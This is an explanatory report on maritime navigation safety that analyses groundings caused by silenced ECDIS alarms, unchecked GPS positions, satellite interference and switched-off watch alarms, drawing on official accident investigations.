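The officer gets about 52 alerts, of which two are real. Perfect detection would hardly change the share of alerts that are real, but cutting the false alert rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 17%. A manufacturer trying to regain officers' trust would achieve much more by removing false alerts than by catching the last few dangers.

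The formula leaves out the consequences. Checking all 52 alerts at 20 seconds each would take about 17 minutes. That is little time to spend on avoiding two groundings if the alerts come over several days, but it may be impossible if they come within half an hour in heavy traffic. The formula also treats each check as separate, although one shoal may set off the same alert repeatedly. It doesn't account for alerts that are correct but useless, such as a warning about a bank that the officer is already steering around.

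Useless alerts may be as much of a problem as false ones. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues asked officers about the ten alarms they typically encountered most. Bridge officers said that 25.5% of these required action and that they read and quickly forgot 32%. The officers answered from memory about kinds of alarm rather than individual alarms, so the figures do not measure how often an alarm is real. But they suggest that an officer who assumes the next alarm needs no action will usually be right.

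### CSL Thames in the Sound of Mull, 2011

The bulk carrier CSL Thames was passing through the Sound of Mull, on the west coast of Scotland, on 9 August 2011. At 10:06 the master handed control of the navigation to the third officer. The master then turned up the music on a portable CD player and went to send routine messages, according to MAIB's *Grounding of CSL Thames in the Sound of Mull* (2012).

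Four minutes later the third officer began turning to starboard to avoid a sailing vessel, then turned farther to avoid another small vessel. At about 10:18 a grounding warning appeared on the ECDIS. It made no sound because the unit had no working connection to a loudspeaker or buzzer. The third officer was looking through the windows and at the radar, and the ECDIS was off to his right. About seven minutes after the warning appeared, the ship hit the bottom at 12 knots, which tore a three-metre fracture in the hull.

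The safety contour was also wrong. It was at 10 metres, and the ship's draught was 10.63 metres. MAIB added 0.9 metres for squat and subtracted 1.4 metres for the tide:

10.63 m + 0.9 m − 1.4 m = 10.13 m

The ship would therefore ground where the chart showed 10.13 metres, before it crossed the contour. In this case the lack of an audible alarm probably mattered more, because the warning appeared while there was still time to turn. MAIB thought the music could have drowned out even a working buzzer.

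The third officer knew the ECDIS was supposed to warn of danger ahead, so he felt no need to check the ship's position during the 15 minutes before the grounding. He would have had more reason to look at the chart if he had known that the alarm could not sound. All the bridge officers had taken a general ECDIS course, but none had asked why the alarm was always silent.

### Kaami in the Little Minch, 2020

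Kaami, a 90-metre cargo ship, left Drogheda in Ireland for Sweden on 21 March 2020, carrying fuel made from commercial waste. The chief officer was busy with the cargo in port, so the master planned the route. The chief officer did not think it was his place to check the master's work, and the company's procedures did not require him to. The route crossed Sgeir Graidach, a charted shoal in the Little Minch, off the west coast of Scotland.

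After the accident, MAIB examined the ship's ECDIS. The safety contour was set to 5 metres, although the ship's deepest draught was 5.4 metres, and nobody had changed it since the crew joined a month earlier. Both look-ahead functions, a corridor and a cone, were off, and every alarm buzzer was set to zero volume. Nobody established who had chosen these settings or why. The master had found the amount of information on the display "too much", but did not feel confident enough to change it.

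An automatic check of the whole route, run after the accident, produced 479 errors. Fifteen of them were on the leg where the ship grounded, including two isolated dangers and the crossing of the safety contour.

The chief officer took over the watch shortly before midnight, ship's time, after about three hours' sleep. He had a lookout with him, but nobody had shown the lookout how the bridge equipment worked, and the two did not discuss the navigation. The ship was on autopilot at 10.6 knots and stayed close to its route.

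At 01:35 UK time, someone on the fishing vessel Ocean Harvest radioed to warn that Kaami was heading into "shoal waters". The chief officer thanked the caller and said he would alter course in a few minutes. He trusted the master's plan and thought the warning referred to the Shiant Islands, about seven nautical miles ahead. He then made the next planned turn, 10 degrees to starboard, towards the shoal. Kaami grounded at 01:41. A helicopter rescued all eight crew, but the ship was a total loss.

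With the look-ahead corridor on, the ECDIS would have given an alarm three minutes before the ship crossed the contour. In that time the ship would have covered about half a nautical mile, roughly 11 times its own length, which should have left room to turn. It is less certain that the chief officer would have turned, because he had just misunderstood a clear warning from another person and was probably tired. However, an alarm that highlighted the danger on the chart would have been much harder to mistake for a warning about islands seven miles away. The buzzers would also have had to be on, because he was not watching the display closely.

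#### The audit a month earlier

The company had audited Kaami between 19 and 23 February 2020. The audit covered voyage planning and the use of ECDIS and found nothing wrong. The auditor did not check the safety contour or the look-ahead functions, and his checklist did not mention specific ECDIS functions. He had been a master, but he had no ECDIS training and had never sailed on a ship that used ECDIS as its main means of navigation.

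The company had already sent its ships a memorandum about safety depths and other ECDIS settings in 2016, after worrying audit findings. Kaami's master and chief officer joined the company later, and nobody had added its lessons to the written procedures or the audit checklist. Both officers had also completed a course on this model of ECDIS and passed an online test.

After the accident, the company began requiring two checks of each voyage plan, and it can now ask a ship for images of its ECDIS screen at any time. Such images could have shown Kaami's settings to someone who knew what to look for.

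### Silencing alarms in harbour and at sea

Officers have a reasonable argument for silencing alarms in pilotage waters, the narrow approaches where a ship often has a local pilot on board. In a marked channel with good visibility, the bridge team is already watching the buoys and banks closely. The ship is always near shallow water, so the ECDIS gives more alerts when officers need it least. DMAIB accepts that the alerts can be a dangerous distraction there, and that disabling or ignoring them may work while attention to navigation is high.

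The captain of one of the world's largest cruise ships wrote to Schliemann-Haug and colleagues that the company required the ship to stay within a narrow route corridor all the way to the pier. During arrivals, the alarm for leaving this corridor sounded every 10 to 15 seconds on 12 unsynchronized displays. It was so loud that the helmsman could not always hear steering orders, so silencing it could make the ship safer.

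In 2014, the ferry Commodore Clipper hit a charted shoal in the approaches to St Peter Port, Guernsey. The crew had ignored the cross-track alarm, the audible alarm was disabled, and the safety contour was unsuitable.

Changing the alarm settings may be better than silencing alarms. One of the two cruise ships the researchers compared used the company's prescribed settings. The other used its captain's more relaxed settings and had about a third as many alarms. The ports, traffic and time of year also differed, so the settings may account for only part of the gap.

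The argument for silencing alarms is much weaker in coastal and open water. An officer there may be alone at night with little to do, and may go long periods without looking at the ECDIS. An audible alarm matters most in those conditions, and fewer alarms sound. DMAIB found it difficult to understand why officers disabled or ignored alarms there too. Its list of groundings includes Dart, whose audible alarm was not working when the OOW fell asleep and the ship left its planned route off Norway in 2013.

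Alarms at sea may be less rare than the study assumed. The number of bridge alarms per hour in the open sea has risen by 197% in nearly two decades, according to a Lloyd's Register report described in Marine Link's *Alarm Fatigue Taskforce Established* (2024). Schliemann-Haug and colleagues, however, found that alarms on the cruise ships they studied were concentrated around ports and busy shipping lanes.

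A likely explanation is that alarms stay off after the reason for silencing them has passed. An officer who mutes a buzzer on the way into port has to remember to turn it on again, and the next officer may never learn that it is off. On Muros, the officers reportedly did not know the password for the alarm settings, and MAIB found that the crew considered the absence of alarms beneficial. On Kaami and CSL Thames, the officers may have taken over an ECDIS that was already silenced. The 30-second limit in the IMO standard addresses this problem for a single alarm, but it does not help when the volume is at zero.

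Crews also bypass safeguards unrelated to charts. MAIB's safety flyer *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) reviewed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and similar accidents since 2009. In 20 of them, the OOW was alone on the bridge at night or in poor visibility, the watch alarm was disabled, or both. Crews saw the watch alarm as a nuisance, and some ships kept its key or code on the bridge. Crews used lookouts for maintenance work and falsified records to avoid penalties. The flyer does not report how common these practices are on ships that avoid accidents, so it cannot show how much they raise the risk.

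A practical compromise would be to silence alarms only for a defined part of the voyage and to require the crew to turn them back on when the pilot leaves. Crews can also remove the causes of unnecessary alarms. In a week on board one cruise ship, a researcher and the engineers dealt with six of the ten most frequent engine-room alarms, which had produced about 21% of the total over the previous six months. Some fixes were as simple as topping up a tank. Nobody has published a similar trial for ECDIS alarms, many of which come from the chart data and cannot be fixed on board.

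### What newer chart standards change

Better chart data should remove some unnecessary alerts. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets standards for digital charts, has developed a new family of data standards called S-100. Ships have been allowed to use ECDIS equipment based on S-100 since 1 January 2026, according to IHO's *Major Milestone Achieved in Transition to Smart Navigation*. Until 2029, new equipment may follow either the old or the revised IMO performance standard. Equipment installed from 1 January 2029 must follow the revised one, according to *The IMO sub-committee on navigation, communications, search and rescue (NCSR 13)* by the classification society DNV.

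The new equipment must let officers define their own safety contours and be able to adjust depths for the water level, according to an IHO circular (2026). Where a detailed grid of depths is available, the ship in the earlier example could have a safety contour at 10.5 metres instead of 20. If the tide added a metre, the ECDIS could move the line to a charted depth of 9.5 metres. A speaker quoted in Riviera's *S-100 will revolutionise navigation* expects this to reduce alert fatigue and the need for workarounds. That seems plausible for depth alarms, but evidence from ships in service will take time to collect.

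The change will also be gradual. IHO's *Standards in Force* lists 12 November 2026 as the starting date for the specification on how the new ECDIS combines its data. Ships can keep older equipment after 2029, and IHO expects to provide the detailed data mainly where it is most valuable. More detailed depth data will not address the cruise captain's main complaint, which was about the route corridor.

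With them, mistakes in the settings will also matter more. When an ECDIS rounds 10.5 metres up to 20, the ship gets a large safety margin that the officer did not request. A system that draws the contour exactly at the requested depth removes that margin. If an officer on a ship like Kaami enters 5 metres when the draught is 5.4 metres, the new ECDIS will accurately draw a contour in water too shallow for the ship.

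## Checking that the displayed position is true

A safe route and well-chosen alarm settings protect a ship only if the electronic chart display (ECDIS) shows the ship's true position. If the displayed position is several miles wrong, ECDIS checks the wrong area of sea for dangers. The officer of the watch (OOW) therefore has to check the position against another source. In 1995 the officers of a cruise ship plotted its position every hour for a day and a half without noticing that it was leaving its route.

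### Royal Majesty, 1995

Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston just after noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. It ran aground at 22:25 the next evening on Rose and Crown Shoal, about ten nautical miles east of Nantucket. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

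The navigator had tested the equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" condition. After the pilot left, he compared the GPS position with the one from Loran-C, a separate system that used radio signals from land stations, and the two positions agreed to within about a mile. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. Satellite data returned briefly, then stopped for good at about 13:12. The cable ran across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, but the NTSB could not determine what had pulled it loose.

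Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning (DR). It estimated the position from the last known one, using the ship's heading and speed, and made no allowance for wind or current. It chirped for one second and then showed "DR" and "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) in small letters. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked. It had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it.

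The receiver went on sending positions to the autopilot, which was in track control. Each message carried a marker showing that the data was invalid, but the manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read it. The autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellite signals to send blank fields or repeat the same position. The receiver's designers assumed that other equipment would recognise the marker. As a result, the autopilot kept the estimated position on the route while wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

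#### A drift of half a knot

The average drift was:

17 nautical miles ÷ 33.5 hours ≈ 0.5 knots

This is about 16 metres a minute. At 14 knots, the ship's speed on the second day, it changes the direction of travel by about two degrees, which nobody could notice by looking at the open sea. The NTSB estimated that a wind-driven current could account for 0.32 knots, and the wind on the ship's tall sides would have added to that.

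For the first hour or two, comparing GPS with Loran-C might not have revealed the error either, because the navigator expected them to differ by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda. Near the American coast, he expected them to agree to within about 500 metres. If the drift was steady, the error had reached 14 miles by five o'clock on the second afternoon.

#### Why the position alarm stayed silent

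The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It continuously calculated its own dead-reckoned position and compared this with the position from the GPS receiver. If the two differed by more than 200 metres, a loud alarm sounded. Otherwise, the autopilot accepted the receiver's position and continued its own calculation from there.

Comparing the receiver's position with the autopilot's was useful while the receiver had satellite signals, because the autopilot calculated its position separately from the ship's compass and speed log. Once the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it used the same compass and speed log. Both calculations left out the effects of wind and current, so they gave practically the same position however far the ship had drifted.

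The alarm was also better at detecting sudden jumps than slow errors, because the autopilot restarted its calculation from each position it accepted. An error that grew by 16 metres a minute might have stayed within the alarm's limit even if the receiver had used a separate compass and log.

The officers had some reason to trust the alarm. In the past, the GPS position had sometimes jumped around for a few minutes, probably because the ship's structure or nearby buildings blocked the satellites. The alarm had usually sounded when this happened. On this voyage it was silent, and the NTSB thought the officers took the silence to mean that the GPS was working. They were relying on a backup alarm instead of reading the GPS receiver's display.

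#### Hourly fixes from the same receiver

The master required the officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plotted positions always agreed with the map on the radar screen, which used the same data. Each time, they read the coordinates from a display that also showed "DR" and "SOL". All the watch officers knew what these letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

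The testimony about Loran-C is harder to interpret. The chief officer said he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. A working Loran-C should have put it about 14 miles west of the GPS position. The Loran-C position was correct at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no evidence of an earlier malfunction. It concluded that the officers did not deliberately cross-check the two systems. The second officer said he treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to verify the GPS.

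According to the NTSB, the company's instructions required a position check at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how to make it or require a comparison of the GPS and Loran-C receivers. An officer could therefore meet the master's requirement for hourly plots without checking the GPS at all. *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident* (Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues, 2003), a causal analysis, describes an hourly cross-check between the two receivers as the ship's procedure, but the NTSB's account of the instructions does not support this.

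#### Buoys, lights and shallow water

On the second evening, the ship should have entered the traffic lanes to Boston, which have a line of buoys along them. At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo about where and when he expected the first buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. The echo probably came from another buoy, 15 miles from the one he expected. When the master telephoned, the chief officer told him the ship had passed the first buoy. He did not mention that he had seen it only on radar, and the master did not ask.

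The second officer took over at 20:00. His lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, but he took no action. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The officer never saw the second buoy but twice told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The master visited the bridge twice during this watch and looked at the plotted positions and the radar map, both of which depended on the GPS receiver.

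At 20:42 someone on a fishing vessel radioed a cruise ship and gave the cruise ship's position. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer heard the call, but thought it reasonable that he did not respond, because the message conveyed no urgency and the position was about 17 miles from where he believed his ship to be. Since he had the wrong position for his ship, a call about it would have seemed to be about another one.

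The second officer had also reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. At 12 miles, it would have shown Nantucket. The crew normally set the depth alarm to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but they had left it at zero, the setting they used in port to avoid constant alarms. At the usual setting, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

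Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows. The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. Ten minutes later the ship swerved, and the master ran to the bridge. He turned on the other radar, set to a range of 12 miles, and saw land less than ten miles away. He ordered the helmsman to turn hard to starboard, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

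### Checks that can fail separately

| Check on Royal Majesty | Where the information came from | Could it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's position alarm | The compass and speed log that the GPS receiver was also using | No |
| Hourly plots on the chart | GPS receiver | No, although its display showed "DR" |
| Master's look at the chart and radar map | GPS receiver | No |
| Loran-C | Radio stations on land | Yes, but nobody compared it properly |
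| Depth alarm | Echo sounder | Yes, but it was at zero |
| Radar picture of the coast | Radar echoes | Yes, but the range was too short |
| Buoys, lights and water colour | The lookouts' and officers' eyes | Yes, but the officers did not act on what they saw or failed to see |

A check helps only if it can fail separately from what it checks. Suppose a position check catches 99% of the errors that leave the check itself unaffected, but one error in five affects both the position and the check. The share of errors that the officer misses is:

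0.20 + (0.80 × 0.01) = 0.208

The officer misses about 21% of the errors. Improving the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% would reduce this only to 20%, while halving the share of errors that affect both the displayed position and the check would reduce it to 11%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why more plotting on Royal Majesty would have helped so little.

Whether two position sources are independent depends on the fault. A second GPS receiver with its own antenna protects against a loose cable on the first, but interference with satellite signals may affect both receivers. A radar range to a headland protects against both problems.

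A spare receiver also helps little if nobody compares it with the one in use. In May 2022 the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of Bond Reef, in Australia's Great Barrier Reef, with a pilot on board. One of its three GPS units was giving false positions, probably because of an antenna fault, according to gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*, which summarises the official Australian report. The ECDIS, radars and Automatic Identification System (AIS) showed the same wrong position.

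After the Royal Majesty grounding, the NTSB recommended that integrated bridge systems compare positions from several independent receivers and warn the crew about discrepancies. It also recommended that critical alarms continue until someone silences them. A ferry accident 28 years later provides evidence of how much a better warning would help.

### Marco Polo, 2023

The ferry Marco Polo was sailing from Trelleborg to Karlshamn in southern Sweden when one of its two GPS receivers failed at 02:00 on 22 October 2023. An old software fault changed the receiver's date to 5 March 2004, and the ECDIS and radars rejected its signal, according to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025). The ECDIS and one radar switched to dead reckoning.

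On this ship the equipment did detect the failure, and alarms sounded repeatedly on several systems for ten minutes. But the watch was changing then. The outgoing second officer knew that the receiver had lost its signal and assumed that his relief knew too. The third officer, who had never sailed this route, thought the problem affected only the other radar. After the crew acknowledged the alarms, the main signs of trouble were a small label on the ECDIS and, on the radar, red digits with the words "Dead Reckoned".

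The ECDIS showed the ship drifting two degrees to starboard, but it was drifting two or three degrees to port. The ship steered 010 degrees instead of the planned 013, which took it still farther left of its route. In thick fog, it passed on the wrong side of the island of Hanö, which rises 58 metres above the sea and gives a clear radar echo. The echo sounder had been off since departure, and the ship struck a shoal at 05:13, carried on, and ran hard aground 11 minutes later.

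The second GPS receiver worked throughout and supplied the ship's AIS broadcasts, so the operator at the Swedish rescue centre could see the ship's true position when the master called at 06:24. The operator told him that the ship appeared to be on a shoal, but the master replied that the ECDIS showed 30 metres of water. The master realised that the ECDIS was wrong only after the operator called again at 06:49 and asked him to check the position on a paper chart, although a correct position had been available on the bridge for almost five hours.

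The investigators attributed the accident to inadequate procedures for navigating safely after losing the GPS signal, and named relying on a single method as a contributing cause. The company has since installed receivers that switch automatically if one fails. This should prevent a repeat of the fault, but it will help less if interference affects both receivers.

### Why officers stop verifying

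The 2018 study of ECDIS users by the British and Danish investigators helps explain why an officer might neglect these checks. Users learn in training to distrust the ECDIS and keep verifying the position by other means, but they rarely find a significant discrepancy, according to a summary by the shipping website Maritime Cyprus. DMAIB found that only users who had experienced inaccurate charts or satellite disruption without warning fully understood why they should check.

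An officer who makes hundreds of checks and finds no faults has good evidence that faults are rare, but much less evidence about how serious a fault would be if nobody caught it. The GPS on Royal Majesty had worked well for about three years before the accident.

Officers also object to the time and attention that manual fixes take. To fix a position manually on an ECDIS, an officer typically measures bearings or distances to charted objects and enters each one as a line on the screen. The master of a cruise ship told the investigators that doing this with a trackball could be "a bit of a headache". If each fix takes two minutes and the officer makes one every 15 minutes, the work takes 32 minutes of a four-hour watch. For most of that time the officer is looking at a screen instead of the traffic, and will probably find nothing wrong. Some users in the study considered the procedure counterproductive.

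This is a good argument against frequent manual plotting in busy water, but it doesn't justify relying on one source. In the open ocean, a half-knot drift takes hours to become dangerous, so one careful comparison an hour would be enough to catch it. Near a reef, the officer may have only minutes to catch the drift and needs a check that takes seconds.

### Radar overlay

Radar overlay lets officers on many ships check the displayed position. The ECDIS places the ship on the chart at its satellite position and draws the radar picture around it. If the position is right, the echo of a headland lies on top of the charted headland. If the position is half a mile too far east, the echo appears half a mile east of the charted headland. The officer can see this without measuring or typing anything.

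Nearly all users with radar connected to their ECDIS considered radar the quickest, easiest and most efficient way to verify the position, according to the study extract in Nautilus International's *ECDIS shortcomings outlined in key MAIB and DMAIB report*. A ten-second check every 15 minutes would take less than three minutes of a four-hour watch.

Inspectors did not always accept radar overlay as a position check. One master said that Australian inspectors expected to see positions plotted on the ECDIS. Critics told the investigators that an overlay does not "fix" a position, that the echoes are too fuzzy and that an auditor cannot easily confirm that anyone looked. DMAIB replied that the same objections apply to parallel indexing, an accepted technique in which the officer checks that the echo of a fixed object moves along a line on the radar screen. Industry guides differed on whether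 overlay was sufficient. DMAIB wanted the international rules to recognise overlay and to keep manual fixing mainly for ships whose radar is not connected to the ECDIS or that have had problems such as false satellite signals.

The proposal is sensible. Plotted positions leave a record, but the many on Royal Majesty's chart were all wrong. Overlay is limited because it needs land or another fixed object within radar range, a small error may be hard to see, and a compass error can rotate the whole radar picture. International rules do not require overlay, and Marco Polo's ECDIS did not have it, but the ship's crew could still have compared the radar picture with the chart by eye.

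A correct position is not enough if the chart is inadequate. On 31 May 2025 the bulk carrier Meshka ran aground in good visibility in the Sound, between Denmark and Sweden. Its ECDIS had only a coarse chart of the area, without buoys or detailed depths. The bridge team passed several buoys without noticing that they were missing from the screen, according to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MESHKA* (2026). The master noticed one about three minutes before the grounding. Officers often look for a buoy because the chart shows it, as Royal Majesty's chief officer did. They also need to check that each buoy they see outside is on the chart.

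### Taking AIS at face value

A passing distance predicted from AIS depends on two satellite positions, the one the other ship broadcasts and the one on the officer's own bridge. An error in either can change the prediction. If the officer's own position is wrong by half a mile in the direction that makes the gap look larger, a vessel that will pass 0.3 miles away may appear to be passing at 0.8 miles. If both positions are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the errors cancel out.

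In the ECDIS study, DMAIB found that AIS was part of every lookout's overview of traffic. Some officers were adamant that nobody should use it to avoid collisions. Others valued it because it gave them ships' names and destinations and showed vessels in radar blind spots. One cruise ship officer admitted, "Probably everyone uses AIS more than they should."

A third officer on a container ship described the better practice of comparing each AIS symbol with the radar's own track of the same vessel. If one symbol is offset from its radar echo, that vessel may be broadcasting a bad position. If all the symbols are offset by the same distance in the same direction, the officer should suspect that their own ship's position is wrong.

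### Jamming and false signals

Position checks matter more now because deliberate interference with satellite signals has spread. The RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* explains that jamming overwhelms the signals with noise, and a ship's receiver may then lose its position altogether. Spoofing uses false signals, which can make a receiver calculate a wrong position without giving an alarm. To the crew, jamming may look like the failure on Marco Polo, and a small, plausible shift from spoofing would look more like the one on Rosco Poplar.

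GNSS interference now affects all the main commercial shipping corridors, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf*. gCaptain reported that the maritime data company Windward measured false position jumps averaging 6,300 kilometres in early 2025, up from 600 in the previous quarter. An officer should easily recognise a jump of that size. A half-mile shift beside a shoal would be more dangerous because it is harder to notice, and an average dominated by huge jumps is a poor guide to how often small shifts occur.

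According to GeoGarage (2026), satellite data corrupted by interference can compromise radar as well as ECDIS, AIS and the autopilot. On Marco Polo, the loss of GPS affected the position shown on the radar screens but not the radar image itself, so the echoes remained a valid check on the ECDIS.

The evidence that interference has caused particular accidents is much weaker than the evidence that it is common. GeoGarage names three accidents as "linked" to it:

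- **Meghna Princess**, a bulk carrier, struck an underwater rock near the Russian port of Ust-Luga in December 2024. The Maritime Executive's *Union* (2025) attributes this to GPS jamming, on the basis of Bangladeshi press reports that drew on an association of merchant navy officers. The ship's AIS track showed signs of spoofing, including positions on land.
- **MSC Antonia**, a container ship, grounded in the Red Sea in May 2025. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea* (2025) described the role of jamming as speculation. Ships in the region had reported hours of GPS interference the day before, and a tracking company attributed anomalies in the ship's AIS positions to likely interference.
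- **Adalynn and Front Eagle** collided in June 2025. GeoGarage does not explain how interference contributed.

The AIS tracks of Meghna Princess and MSC Antonia are good evidence of interference near the ships, but they do not show what position the ECDIS displayed, whether the crew believed it, or whether another error put the ship in danger. Marco Polo broadcast a correct AIS position while its ECDIS showed a position miles off, so a false AIS track does not prove that the bridge displays were wrong. Many ships with erratic tracks pass through the same waters safely.

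The Swedish investigators checked whether a problem with outside signals had made Marco Polo's GPS receiver lose its position. The national satellite positioning service told them it had registered no GPS disruption in the area. A Danish correction signal was unreliable that night, but experts said it could not have caused the loss. The receiver's alarm log showed the date fault, and a recording of the radar screen showed the ship passing between Hanö and the mainland. Without the log, the ferry's loss of GPS position in the Baltic in 2023 could easily have been counted as a suspected jamming case.

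## Staying attentive through a quiet watch

In several accidents since 2015, the officer of the watch (OOW) was asleep, absent or drunk, and the bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) was off. Research on attention suggests that using the alarm on every ship would solve only part of the problem. An officer who is awake but thinking about something else may be little better at comparing a radar echo with the chart than one who is asleep.

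### Why monitoring is hard

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators sometimes missed submarines on long patrols. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test to find out why and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in one small step each second, and had to press a key whenever it made a double step. This happened twelve times in each half-hour, or in about 0.7% of the 1,800 movements.

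Participants missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the second. The miss rate rose only slightly over the rest of the two-hour session. Performance declined much less when participants alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or when someone told them whether their responses were right. An OOW on a quiet night usually gets neither such breaks nor such feedback.

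In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied this research to industrial control rooms. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to check that the automation is working. If people can't watch a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour, an alarm has to monitor it instead, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge also doubted that keeping a log would hold operators' attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Royal Majesty's officers did much the same when they copied positions from a receiver marked "DR".

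Later experiments confirmed that people miss automation failures but showed that boredom is only part of the reason. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people do two manual tasks in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. They caught nearly all of them when monitoring was their only task. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that monitoring is tiring in itself, so an uneventful watch should not count as rest.

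These percentages do not apply directly to a ship's bridge. Mackworth's signal lasted about a second, while the lights of an approaching ship may be visible for half an hour. An OOW can also walk around and has other work to do. However, investigators now treat the decline as a practical problem. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding* (2023), on the cargo ship BBC Marmara, cites a 2017 textbook for the claim that vigilance can fall within five minutes and is very likely to have fallen after 20, which is early in a four-hour watch.

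### How the watch alarm works

International rules require the BNWAS to be on whenever a ship is under way at sea. The IMO standard lets it stay dormant for between 3 and 12 minutes after each reset. It then shows a light on the bridge and, if nobody responds, sounds a series of alarms. At 16 knots, a ship with a 12-minute interval covers this distance before the light comes on:

16 knots × (12 ÷ 60) hours = 3.2 nautical miles

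| Stage | Time and distance with a 3-minute interval | Time and distance with a 12-minute interval |
|---|---|---|
| Light on the bridge | 3 min, 0.8 miles | 12 min, 3.2 miles |
| Sound on the bridge | 3 min 15 s, 0.9 miles | 12 min 15 s, 3.3 miles |
| Alarm for the master or another officer | 3 min 30 s, 0.9 miles | 12 min 30 s, 3.3 miles |
| Alarm for other crew who can help | 5 min, 1.3 miles | 14 min, 3.7 miles |

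If the master then takes two minutes to reach the bridge, the ship covers another half mile. A shorter interval between resets leaves more room to turn, but the OOW has to respond more often, about 80 times in a four-hour watch at 3-minute intervals compared with about 20 times at 12-minute intervals.

A single action resets the BNWAS. The OOW may press a button, or the system may accept signals from other equipment, such as a radar trackball or an infrared movement sensor. The standard describes these inputs as registering the officer's "physical activity and mental alertness", but a movement sensor registers only physical activity.

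### BBC Marmara, 2021

BBC Marmara was sailing from Foynes in Ireland to Scrabster in northern Scotland. On the evening of 24 July 2021, the second officer spent about three hours drinking beer and Jägermeister with crewmates at an informal wake for a relative of one of them. He took over the watch shortly before midnight. Two of these crewmates soon joined him on the bridge with three more cans of beer from the master.

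By 00:58 the second officer was alone on the bridge. The company required a lookout during darkness, but the ordinary seaman assigned to the job, who had been at the wake, was not there. The ship was under heading control, and at 02:10 it went past a planned turn. The cross-track alarm on the electronic chart display (ECDIS) sounded 15 times before the second officer changed course, to a heading that would take the ship back to its route and then across it.

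The voyage data recorder picked up loud snoring at 02:48. The ECDIS look-ahead alarm, set to give only two minutes' warning, went off at 03:30. At 03:32 the ship ran onto the island of Eilean Trodday at 11.2 knots.

The BNWAS worked when investigators tested it afterwards. The crew usually left it off because they found the resets inconvenient, and the master left its key on the bridge. Had it been on, even at the longest permitted interval, it would have sounded an alarm in the master's or another officer's quarters by about 03:01, half an hour before the grounding. MAIB concluded that the grounding "might have been averted". That caution is appropriate because someone would still have had to wake up and act.

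The ship's records did not reveal the problem. They showed the ordinary seaman on watch from midnight to four every day in July, and the deck log listed him as lookout when the ship grounded. A remote audit in October 2020 had found nothing wrong. An auditor on board might also have found nothing, because ships are rarely at sea during audits and the voyage data recorder was not connected to the BNWAS.

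### Five other ships with the alarm off

| Ship and year | What the watchkeeper was doing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ruyter, 2017 | Master had left the bridge after drinking before the watch | Ran aground on Rathlin Island, Northern Ireland |
| Priscilla, 2018 | OOW distracted, possibly asleep, for about two hours | Ran aground in the Pentland Firth, Scotland |
| Emma Janneke, 2022 | Master asleep for at least an hour and a half | Crossed a bank in the Dover Strait without grounding |
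| Kairit, 2024 | Chief officer asleep for about an hour | Master woke in time to turn away from the Danish coast |
| NCL Salten, 2025 | Second officer asleep | Ran ashore in a Norwegian fjord |

The bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS), which sounds an alarm if nobody presses a button in time, was best suited to what happened on Ruyter. The ship drifted off its planned track with nobody on the bridge to correct it. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Ruyter* (2018) notes that the BNWAS could have alerted the chief officer.

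NCL Salten ran ashore at a reported 16 knots and stopped on the lawn of a house. According to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025), the second officer admitted falling asleep and said no alarm had sounded. An inspection after the ship was refloated confirmed that the bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) had been off. A spokesperson for the Norwegian Maritime Authority said the accident might not have happened with the alarm on.

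The master of Kairit might have turned the alarm on after leaving port but could not remember, and the chief officer did not recall whether it was on at the midnight handover, according to *MV Kairit* (2025), by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit (MSIU). A routine check at the handover would have shown whether it was on.

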